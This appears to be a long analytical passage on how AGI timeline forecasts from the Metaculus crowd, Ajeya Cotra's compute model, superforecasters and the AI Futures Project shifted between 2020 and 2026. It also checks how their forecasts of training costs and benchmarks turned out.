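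Part of the median's fall may have come from a change in who was forecasting. Another of Leong's commenters noted that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month, and asked whether the old forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with earlier dates had joined. The second explanation is a serious possibility because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. If the site already used its present formula, and the 70 newcomers had the most recent forecasts, they would have had about 87% of the total weight. The median could then have fallen by six years without any of the original 284 changing their forecasts. Many of them probably did update, so 87% is an upper limit.

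The blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) shows how quickly the Metaculus median could move. The median was November 2032 at about 2 pm on 19 April, June 2032 less than three hours later, and February 2032 by the next morning.

Another possible cause was a post on the forum Less Wrong at the beginning of April, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, announced that he had become extremely pessimistic about humanity's chances. He said little new about dates, but the post alarmed many readers. *Mantic Monday* noted that many of Metaculus' AI forecasters read Less Wrong, and that an earlier debate there had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points. It also raised the concern of an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others have. The papers and the post came out within days of each other, so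 their effects can't be separated by timing.

The decline may have started before any of this. The weak question's median had already fallen from 2047 in October 2021 to 2042 by early spring 2022. One commenter looked at the plot of the general question and placed the turning point in December 2021, too early for PaLM or Chinchilla to have caused it. Another thought the data were too noisy to pick a month, but suggested a possible cause in chain-of-thought prompting, which has a language model write out its intermediate steps and was attracting attention around then.

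Forecasters cited other systems too, with weaker links to the dates.

- DeepMind released Gato in May, after the weak median had already fallen to January 2032. The XPT team said that it had surprised the Metaculus community. It could explain at most the next three years, to January 2029. It is at least relevant to the rule that a single system must pass all four tests.
- Stable Diffusion, another image generator, came out in August. The weak median hardly moved between July and October, and the general median was later in September than it had been in July. The team mentions it among the "astounding" models behind the crowd's shift, but even the timing doesn't fit.
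- Nine days after the release of ChatGPT, the weak median was October 2027, at most 14 months earlier than at the end of October. The blogger who recorded it concluded that if ChatGPT had moved the date at all, it wasn't by much.

### Cotra's reasons

Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that her odds had risen by a factor of about 3, from 15:85 to 35:65, so everything she had learned since 2020 would have to be about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

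The table has her reasons for an earlier date roughly in her own order of importance, followed by two that pushed the other way.

| Reason | What it changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research may be enough | What she counted as sufficient | Earlier |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills quickly | Training requirement | Earlier |
| Scaling up a language model deserves its own anchor | Training requirement | Earlier |
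| Investment, and AI itself, will speed up research | Growth of spending, chips and algorithms | Earlier |
| Deep learning had continued to improve with scale | Confidence in the model's premise | Slightly earlier |
| Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected | No particular input | Earlier, by an uncertain amount |
| Computation in 2020 was cheaper than she had thought | FLOP per dollar | Earlier |
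| Large models need more data than she had assumed | Training requirement | Later |
| Companies were slow to turn language models into products | No particular input | Later |

In 2020 Cotra pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. This is partly a redefinition, like switching from the Metaculus general question to the weak one. But anyone who accepts her argument that this automation would speed up AI research should also expect the original system sooner. If AI researchers would need ten more years to build a system that can do science, AI that makes their field progress ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

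With the lower bar, training also seemed to need less compute. Cotra's longest training horizons were for models that learn unfamiliar skills. She hadn't seen evidence that the compute needed for this kind of training was falling, but she had decided that a model working on AI code might not need such training, because its tasks would be close to its training data.

That led her to give separate weight to the possibility that a much larger language model would be enough. Her short-horizon anchor assumed an average of about 32 seconds of experience per training example, but a language model needs only about one. This reduces the compute requirement by a factor of 32, equivalent to about four years of growth at the rates in the simplified version of her model.

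An intern at Open Philanthropy had already added this option to the model by early 2021. Cotra said in her *AMA* that scaling up GPT-3 would imply a median of 2040 if her other assumptions stayed the same. If she had been sure of this anchor, the training requirement alone could have produced her whole revision. She gave it significant but not full weight, so the rest of the revision must have come from her other reasons.

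Correcting the price of computation moved Cotra's timeline once, by a little under three years. Her point about research was more open-ended, because she now expected profitable AI products to attract more research money and AI tools to do some of the work. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when newer data suggested one year. She did not list faster measured growth in algorithmic efficiency among her reasons, although Astral Codex Ten has since identified algorithmic progress as the input the model got most wrong.

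### One paper, two directions

Chinchilla seems to have moved the crowd's date earlier, but Cotra listed it as a reason for a later date. Her model starts with the size of the network and calculates how much data it needs. In her 2020 formula, the data grew with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, but Chinchilla suggested that it grows in direct proportion.

If the old and new rules require the same amount of data for a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the new rule requires about four times as much as the old one for a model with Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters. In the simplified model, that delays the date when training becomes affordable by just under two years. The true delay would be longer, because Chinchilla also showed that developers had been training models of GPT-3's size on too little data.

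Forecasters who start from a level of performance conclude the opposite, that developers will reach any given level sooner if they can now get the same performance with less computation. One commenter on Cotra's post argued that she should have drawn this conclusion too. A brain can't easily get more data, since that would take a longer life or faster neurons, so it may compensate by being larger than an artificial network would need to be. In that case a model much smaller than a brain could match it. Another commenter replied that a small model trained for longer would still learn new things more slowly than a person does, and that learning speed is what matters for AGI.

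The disagreement over Chinchilla is good evidence that Cotra and the crowd were not simply copying each other. They interpreted the same result using different models of what it takes to build AI.

### Who moved first

The Metaculus crowd publicly revised its dates before Cotra did. The weak question's median shifted earlier by about 18 years between October 2021 and July 2022, and the general question's by about 21 years between the spring and July of 2022. Cotra published her ten-year revision that August. But her thinking may have shifted before the crowd's, because she described the revision as a record of gradual changes over two years, and the 2040 variant of her model was more than a year older than the April papers.

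Over the full two years, from August 2020 to July 2022, the weak question's median moved only about three years earlier, from 2032 to March 2029, because most of its well-known fall reversed the rise of 2021. Cotra's date moved ten years earlier over the same period, or 15 if measured from the 2055 she gave in a podcast interview in January 2021.

The gap between the published dates is also a poor measure of how much the two sides disagreed. In February 2021 Metaculus's date was 2035 and Cotra's was around 2050, but she told a reader that 2035 was a reasonable median for the weak question and that her own might be sooner. By October 2021 the crowd's date was 2047, only three years from her 2050. But if she still held her February view of the weak question, she and the crowd now disagreed about it by at least 12 years.

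Cotra's revision had no obvious effect on Metaculus. The weak median hardly changed in the months after it, and the general median rose to 2043 in September. By 31 October the general median was 2040, the same as hers. Some users may have moved towards her number, but the general median had swung by seven years over the summer, so the match could also have been chance.

### How much the forecasts borrowed from each other

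In September 2020, Cotra posted her draft report on Less Wrong, where many of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus could easily have read it, but nobody recorded how much weight they gave it.

Other forecasters also influenced Cotra. She said in her *AMA* that people who read an early draft, including some whose own dates were fairly late, thought she gave too little weight to short and medium training horizons, so she raised those weights. In 2022 she moved her date earlier partly because AI had beaten forecasters' predictions on benchmarks, which she treated as the best available guide to near-term progress. She also worried about the influence of her social circle, where for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. She thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said they were too early.

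The XPT teams then drew on both crowd and model dates. The team that cited Metaculus also listed Cotra's revision, the AI Impacts survey and Holden Karnofsky's estimates. Karnofsky had combined several approaches, including Cotra's biological anchors model, to estimate about a 50% chance of TAI by 2060. Cotra's work therefore appears in that list twice, and a third time to the extent that Metaculus users had relied on it.

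Shared sources matter because people usually treat agreement as a sign that errors have cancelled out. Suppose two forecasts each have a typical error of σ years, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

If σ is 10 years and the errors are independent, averaging the two forecasts reduces the typical error to about 7 years. If ρ is 0.8, the average has a typical error of 9.5 years, so the second forecast adds almost nothing. Errors can be correlated even if neither forecaster has seen the other's date, for example if both overreact to PaLM.

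Borrowing can also hide a disagreement. A Metaculus user whose own evidence points to 2060, and who gives equal weight to Cotra's 2040, would enter 2050. An XPT team that sees 2040 and 2050 might conclude that the two sources roughly agree, even though the user's own evidence pointed to a date 20 years later than Cotra's. To detect the disagreement, the team would need to know what the user believed before reading Cotra, which Metaculus doesn't collect.

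## How the gaps changed from 2023 to 2026

By October 2026, the Metaculus crowd and the researchers who built the best-known compute model gave dates within about three years of each other, while superforecasters still expected AGI more than fifteen years later than either. The forecasts of 2023 were further apart. In spring 2023, the median for Metaculus's weak AGI question was January 2026, according to The Decoder, down from October 2027 in December 2022. In January 2023, eight Samotsvety members each gave a year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, and the median was 2038. They were very unsure of these dates, and one member who gave 2039 also gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2027. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in May, had a median of 2036 for transformative AI with its default inputs, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The superforecasters'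 most recent date was still 2060, from the 2022 tournament (XPT).

### Metaculus, there and back

| When | Weak question | General question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| About November 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| December 2024 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
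| August 2025 | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

A saved web page can be older than its storage date. One Metaculus page with a general median of November 2031 has a storage date in late 2025 but lists 1,421 forecasters. The question already had 1,499 in February 2025, so the page must be from before then. The date of the November 2024 row is also an estimate based on forecaster counts, since its page lists eight fewer forecasters than the December page.

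The general median moved more than two years earlier over the winter of 2024–25. The weak median moved only about five months earlier between November and December. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* links the short timelines of early 2025 to OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.

Between February and October 2025, the general median then shifted to a date more than three years later. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that by that autumn the reasoning models' skills had not carried over to other tasks as well as people had hoped, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, were too unreliable to use. Many people also considered GPT-5 a flop, although its abilities fit the existing trend. Wiblin had suspected that more than half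 of the year's progress came from letting models use more computation on each question, which adds to the cost of every answer. Longterm Wiki's summary of the 80,000 Hours episode adds that training by trial and error was very inefficient and that models couldn't keep learning after training ended.

These reasons come from people who follow AI closely, and Metaculus users may have had others. The general median was already July 2032 in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, so disappointment with that model probably explains only part of the move.

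Metaculus lets users list "key factors" on a question and vote on them, but the lists don't explain why the forecasts moved. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the factor with the most votes on the general question in March 2026 was a war between China and Taiwan, with 84 votes. The page labelled its impact "earlier", along with that of strong US regulation and of AI companies losing their funding, and it labelled the impact of more reliable agents "later". Either the labels were the wrong way round or users had misunderstood them. The factors are also mostly possible future events, so even correct labels would do little to explain why somebody had changed a forecast.

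### A date that stays two years away

Between July 2025 and July 2026, the weak median moved almost 16 months later. At each of the five readings in that period it was 22 to 25 months in the future. A forecast can behave like this without any bad news. Suppose forecasters think that the chance of a qualifying system arriving in any month, if none has arrived yet, is always h. The median wait in months is then

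ln 2 / −ln(1 − h)

With h at about 2.8%, the wait is 24 months. If a month passes and nothing happens, the forecasters still expect to wait 24 months, so their date moves one month later. The weak question's date moved later only slightly faster than this over that year, which is weak evidence that its forecasters had become pessimistic about AI.

The pattern ended between July and October 2026, when the weak median moved almost a year earlier, to less than a year away, and the general median moved almost two years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but the timing alone doesn't show that the release caused the shift, and no forecasters' reasons for it are on record. The weak question gained 65 comments between June and October, compared with 25 between March and June. If the extra attention also brought in new forecasts, Metaculus's weighting would have given them a lot of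 influence.

In October, the weak question's lower quartile was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. So the crowd gave about a 25% chance that a company had already announced a qualifying system but nobody had confirmed it yet. This is possible because the question resolves to the date of the announcement, not the confirmation.

In October 2025, the middle half of the forecast on the general question ran from October 2028 to June 2045. A year later it ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The lower quartile had moved about six months earlier, the median two years and seven months, and the upper quartile more than eight and a half years. Most of the change must have come from forecasters who had expected late dates, since those who already expected AGI before 2030 had little room to move earlier.

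Earlier forecasts had long tails because, if AGI hasn't arrived by 2029, it has probably turned out harder than expected, and governments have had more time to agree on regulation or a pause. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of Metaculus with Manifold's markets, therefore predicts that the chance of AGI will rise quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. By October 2026 the crowd was giving much less weight to a long delay, at least to one lasting into the 2040s.

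Over the 20 months from February 2025 to October 2026, the general median moved only seven months later. If forecasters had learned only that AGI hadn't arrived, they should have moved it much further. In February 2025 they gave a 25% chance of arrival by 10 October 2026. Once that date passed without AGI, the new median should have been the date by which the old forecast reached 62.5%, because 25% + 0.5 × 75% = 62.5%. A straight line between the old median and the old upper quartile puts that date in April 2034, though a realistic curve, with more of the probability in the first few years, would put it somewhat earlier. The actual median was November 2030, so other news during those 20 months made the crowd's median perhaps two or three years earlier than it would otherwise have been.

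### The model authors' dates

| When | Who | Event | Median, unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* scenario | AI takes over programming | 2027 (most likely year) |
| April 2025 | Eli Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
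| April 2026 | Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Both | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April |

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Its superhuman coder is similar to the later Automated Coder but somewhat stronger. The year in the title was the one the team considered most likely (the mode), which comes before the median when a forecast has a long late tail. The model behind the scenario gave December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to have mistakes he didn't know about.

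In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* about newspaper coverage of the project's new model, released the month before. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with a new median, they wrote. The four newspapers had also attributed the results on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's inputs. Somebody who made both mistakes would see a move of about five years, from 2027 to early 2032, while Lifland's own median had moved by one to two years.

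Both forecasters then moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier over three months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their reasons, most of which concern METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. METR had released a new version showing a faster trend, and new systems had kept pace with that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time it takes for task length to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length that he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage 80% of the time, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

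By a rough calculation, Kokotajlo's switch to a faster doubling time shortened his forecast about three times as much as his lower task-length requirement did. In April 2026 the best systems could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. Reaching the earlier requirement of three years of work, or about 6,000 hours, would take about 12 more doublings. That is 66 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 48 months at 4, a difference of 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves another six months. The project's own model assumes that the doublings speed up over time, which makes both effects smaller, but the change in doubling time probably still had the larger effect.

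The update also cites the growing use of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still predicted that AI would soon automate their work. The forecasters gave this a little weight, partly because they would have treated silence from the companies as evidence against early dates.

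In an account recorded in July, Wiblin said he had moved his AGI date about a year earlier for similar reasons. Useful agents had arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed, AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected, and Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research. He had also changed his mind about the cost of long computations after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that AI's costs on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of the cost of a person. He thought a one-year change was typical of the people he reads.

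Metaculus forecasters did not at first follow Kokotajlo and Lifland toward earlier dates. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the two moved their forecasts a year and a half earlier, while the weak median moved ten months later. The general median moved eight months earlier over the same period, but all of that movement happened by March, and by July the median had slipped back two months. Forecasters on the weak question may not have considered coding agents relevant, since better programming doesn't help an AI win an Atari game or pass a Turing test. This is a guess, and it works less well for the general question, which includes a programming test.

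The August 2026 forecasts are also hard to compare with Metaculus because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead assumed that AI would progress as fast as was technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. Some of the earlier forecasts had assumed this too, but not consistently. Metaculus users have to allow for regulation and pauses, and by July, as Wiblin notes, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they wanted the world to be able to carry out a coordinated pause. A Metaculus user who agreed completely with the three forecasters about the technology could therefore give a date a year or more later than theirs.

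### Manifold's late dates

A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* market said the once large gap between Manifold and Metaculus seemed to have closed, with both at 2030. It reopened as the market's expected year rose from 2031 in Manifold's figures for April 2025 to 2034 a month later. Two readings from the same day in March 2026 showed 2036 and 2038, and by May the page showed 2046.

The page shows a mean and counts all later years as 2049, so moving about 10% of the probability from 2030 to 2049 raises the figure by two years, the difference between the two readings in March. For the mean to reach 2046, more than 80% of the market's probability would have to be on 2049 if the rest averaged 2030. No other forecast from 2026 has nearly that much probability on dates that late.

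Traders probably hadn't become so sceptical about AI in two months. Commenters had pointed out that nobody was planning to hold the demanding Turing test the market depends on. A trader who expects the market to stay open because no test is held has reason to buy 2049, however capable AI becomes. One trader's large bet or a display fault could also produce such a figure.

### The 2026 panel

*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports on a survey about AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this agreement, assuming it happens.

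The question counts a system as AGI if it is commercially available and meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

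These medians are earlier than they would be without the condition, because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees or agrees only after 2100. If G(t) is the probability by year t given agreement before 2100, the overall probability is

F(t) = 0.8 × G(t)

for any year up to 2100. The experts' figures become 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and a straight line between the last two reaches 50% in about 2057. The superforecasters' 2047 likewise becomes a 40% chance by 2047. If the later half of their forecast is spread out like the experts', their overall median is about 2054. Both results treat the group's median answers as if they came from one person, so they are approximate.

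On a like-for-like comparison, superforecasters' median date moved six or seven years earlier after the XPT. Without the condition that AI arrives by 2100, it moved from 2060 to about 2054. With the condition, it moved from about 2054 to 2047. The conditional XPT date is an estimate. The XPT superforecasters gave 2060 for a 50% chance and 2120 for a 95% chance, which on a straight line gives 80% by 2100, the same as the panel. Their forecast reaches half of that, 40%, in about 2054. Comparing 2060 directly with 2047 gives a move of 13 years, which is too large because only the 2047 date includes the condition.

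The panel's definition of success is still much harder to meet than the XPT's. An AI could meet all four XPT requirements by holding a conversation, answering exam questions, solving programming problems and playing one video game. The panel's AGI has to beat strong professionals at law, accounting, management and every other kind of desk work, so a single profession that AI can't master would delay it. The cost limit will probably matter less. If AI's costs on other work are anything like the 3% that Redwood found on METR's tasks, they are far below the 500% limit.

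The experts' answers give some idea of how many years the harder definition adds. Experts in the XPT gave a median date of 2046 for advanced AI. The panel's experts gave 2050, or about 2057 without the condition, which is 11 years later than the XPT median. Experts are unlikely to have become more sceptical between 2022 and 2026, so the definition and the change of people probably account for at least those 11 years. If the definition delayed the superforecasters' date by a similar amount, they would now expect a system that passes the four XPT tests in the early 2040s. That estimate is speculative, because only 23 or 24 experts answered the XPT question and the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

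The XPT question about Nick Bostrom is closer in form to the panel question, since both depend on informed people agreeing that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm this by 2050 and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100. In 2026 they gave a more than 40% chance that most panelists would agree by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. Their probability for 2050 had roughly doubled, while their probability for 2100 had hardly changed. Superforecasters already mostly believed in 2022 that AGI would come eventually, and they now expect it sooner.

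A question that the same people answered twice gives better evidence of movement. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 on the scale is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about half in nine months. Of the individual forecasters, 74% ended within one level of their first forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one level.

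Superforecasters also gave an earlier conditional date for AGI than the experts did, whereas in the 2022 XPT their date was 14 years later than the experts'. They also predicted faster progress than the experts on the panel's short-range question about long software tasks. Superforecasters no longer give later dates than other panelists, but they still give later dates than Metaculus users and model authors.

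### Which gaps closed

The table uses the Metaculus general question for the crowd and one set of forecasts at a time for the models. Superforecasters gave no new AGI date between the XPT and the 2026 panel, so the rows up to December 2025 use 2060. In the last two rows, the first figure uses the panel's conditional median of 2047 and the second uses the unconditional estimate of 2054.

| When | Model or model author's date | Crowd later than model | Superforecasters later than crowd | Superforecasters later than model |
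|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Cotra, 2040 | 0 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| May 2023 | Direct Approach, 2036 | – | – | 24 years |
| April 2025 | Lifland, 2030 | About 0 | 30 years | 30 years |
| December 2025 | Lifland, early 2032 | 1 year | 27 years | 28 years |
| April–May 2026 | Lifland, mid-2030 | 2 years | 14 or 21 years | 17 or 24 years |
| October 2026 | Lifland, just before mid-2030 | About half a year | 16 or 23 years | 17 or 24 years |

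The crowd's date was about three and a half years later than Kokotajlo's in December 2025, four years later in April 2026 and two and a half years later in October 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model with different inputs, and their dates are about two years apart. By October 2026, the crowd's date was closer to Lifland's than Kokotajlo's was.

The model authors may now expect general AI later than the crowd does, reversing the previous order. The Automated Coder is only the project's first milestone. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, comes later and matches the general question more closely. In April, the authors' dates for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, according to AI Futures Project. If Lifland expects TED-AI two years after the Automated Coder, for example, his date is around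 2032, more than a year after the crowd's. In 2022 the Metaculus general question and the published compute model were twelve years apart. That gap has closed, but part of the agreement comes from replacing the model, since Cotra's successors estimate the requirement differently.

The gap between superforecasters and the other two groups is about as wide as it was in 2022 if the condition is removed, and only a few years narrower if it isn't. But the events being forecast differ. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a later date than the crowd for an easier event, so the 20-year gap understated their disagreement. The 2026 panel's event was harder than the crowd's in most respects (although it doesn't require a robot), so the gap of 16 or 23 years overstates the disagreement. If superforecasters would date the XPT's four tests in the early 2040s, they still disagree with Metaculus by something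 over ten years, about half as much as in 2022.

Part of the remaining gap may be a disagreement about how far success at programming carries over to other work. The AI Futures forecasts rely heavily on programming, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train AI on millions of attempts. The panel's definition of AGI requires it to do every desk job, including those where it takes months to tell whether the work was good. Wiblin describes a San Francisco shop whose bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 under an AI manager, mostly because of the rent. On a new benchmark that gives AI a month of office work based on thousands of disorganised files, the leading model fully completed a task about 3% of the time.

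Given these results, someone could expect both an Automated Coder in 2030 and the panel's AGI in the 2040s without contradiction. The modellers expect a much shorter gap between the two, because they think automated researchers would quickly fix the remaining weaknesses. Wiblin thinks AI is also improving at the disorganised tasks, but he knows of no measurement that shows whether its ability at them is catching up with its programming ability or falling further behind.

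## How the forecasts that can be checked have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival yet, because none of the questions about it has resolved. But some of the forecasts used to estimate the dates can now be checked. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (XPT) and Ajeya Cotra both forecast the cost of computation in the mid-2020s, and XPT participants also forecast how well AI would do on several tests.

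### What the largest training run cost

The superforecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra expected a $1 billion run by 2025. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost $400 million to train, according to a comment under *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of Tom Davidson's takeoff model. By that estimate, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of about 11 and Cotra was too high by a factor of 2.5. However, most of the run presumably took place in 2024, and Cotra's path implied about $250 million for that year, which would be too low by a factor of 1.6.

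The superforecasters missed by much more than they thought likely. They typically gave a 5% chance to a cost above $70 million, and their median for 2050 was about $300 million. Even after adjusting for inflation, GPT-4.5 seems to have cost more than they expected anyone to spend on a single training run in 2050.

The price of computation is harder to judge. Hadshar reported in 2023 that Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and that Cotra's 2022 forecast was bound to prove more accurate than theirs. If Hadshar's projection of 6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar for 2025 is right, Cotra's 3.8 × 10^18 was too low by a factor of 1.6, and the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17 was too low by a factor of about 9, or 7 after adjusting for the earlier year they were forecasting.

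Finished training runs, however, suggest that compute was more expensive than Cotra's 2022 price. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 blog post, cites Epoch AI's estimates of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4 probably cost around $50 million, or 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. GPT-4.5 got at least 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, but the run would have needed 15 times its minimum of 10^26 FLOP to match Cotra's price. Estimates based on chip prices are probably lower because they assume that developers keep their chips busier and have fewer other costs than they actually do.

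Cotra's model depends on the product of budget and FLOP per dollar, so errors in the two can cancel.

| | Largest run | FLOP per dollar | Computation in the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, for 2024 | $35m | 7 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Cotra's 2020 inputs, for 2025 | $1bn | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Cotra's 2022 chip price with the same budget | $1bn | 3.8 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^27 |
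| GPT-4.5 | $400m | At least 2.5 × 10^17 | More than 10^26 |

Cotra's 2020 inputs were the most accurate on this measure, at most four times too high. The superforecasters' estimates were at least four times too low. Cotra's 2022 correction made her forecast worse, by up to a factor of 38, although a larger run in 2025 would reduce that error.

Growth rates affect an arrival date more than starting values do. *Takeoff speeds update* takes recent trends from Epoch AI, and the table shows them converted to doubling times.

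| Time to double | Superforecasters | Cotra | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | About 9 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years | About 8 months |

Cotra and the superforecasters both underestimated the pace of change in every row. Cotra was closer on spending and chips, and the superforecasters were closer on algorithms, though their question was only about image classifiers. These results are provisional, because the forecasts run for decades from 2024 or 2025 and the trends cover only a few years around their start. Cotra expected spending to grow very fast until 2025 and then slow down. *Takeoff speeds update* also predicts a slowdown by about 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost each company hundreds of billions of dollars.

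### The review of the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares participants' forecasts on these questions with what happened. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. According to the institute's summary, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

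The typical participant did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to do slightly better than the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

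The two groups differed in accuracy on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU is the multiple-choice exam also used in the Metaculus general question, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
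| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress also surprised the experts, but less than it surprised the superforecasters. The superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so their errors on AI don't come from a general tendency to expect slow technological progress. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about 30 times the real amount. The experts were further off on both questions.

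The superforecasters overestimated progress in two technologies that need expensive plants, one of them hydrogen, and underestimated progress in AI, which improves through software and larger computers. A forecaster who relied on how technologies have usually developed could make both mistakes, by expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did and hydrogen to get cheaper as solar panels had.

### Metaculus and other open crowds

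An XPT team argued that Metaculus users expect technology too soon, citing a study that had few resolved AI questions. The site's own AGI questions also provide little evidence so far. In spring 2023, the median forecast for the weak AGI question was January 2026. That question is still open, which fits the study's conclusion. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median comes too early half the time, and the question could still resolve to an earlier announcement.

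The crowd's forecasts may also have been too early at some times and too late at others. In October 2021 its median for the same question was 2047, which now looks much too late even to the crowd. Any measure of its bias will therefore depend on which months the analyst samples.

Metaculus has a good general forecasting record. Metaculus (2026) reviews eleven of its analyses and reports that a team of its best human forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons, although the margin in one could have been chance. The questions covered near-term events on many subjects. Skill at answering them may carry over to a question about AI in 2035, but the comparisons don't test this.

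Epoch AI reviewed how well another open crowd, the 421 people who took a survey by AI Digest, had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| What they forecast | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
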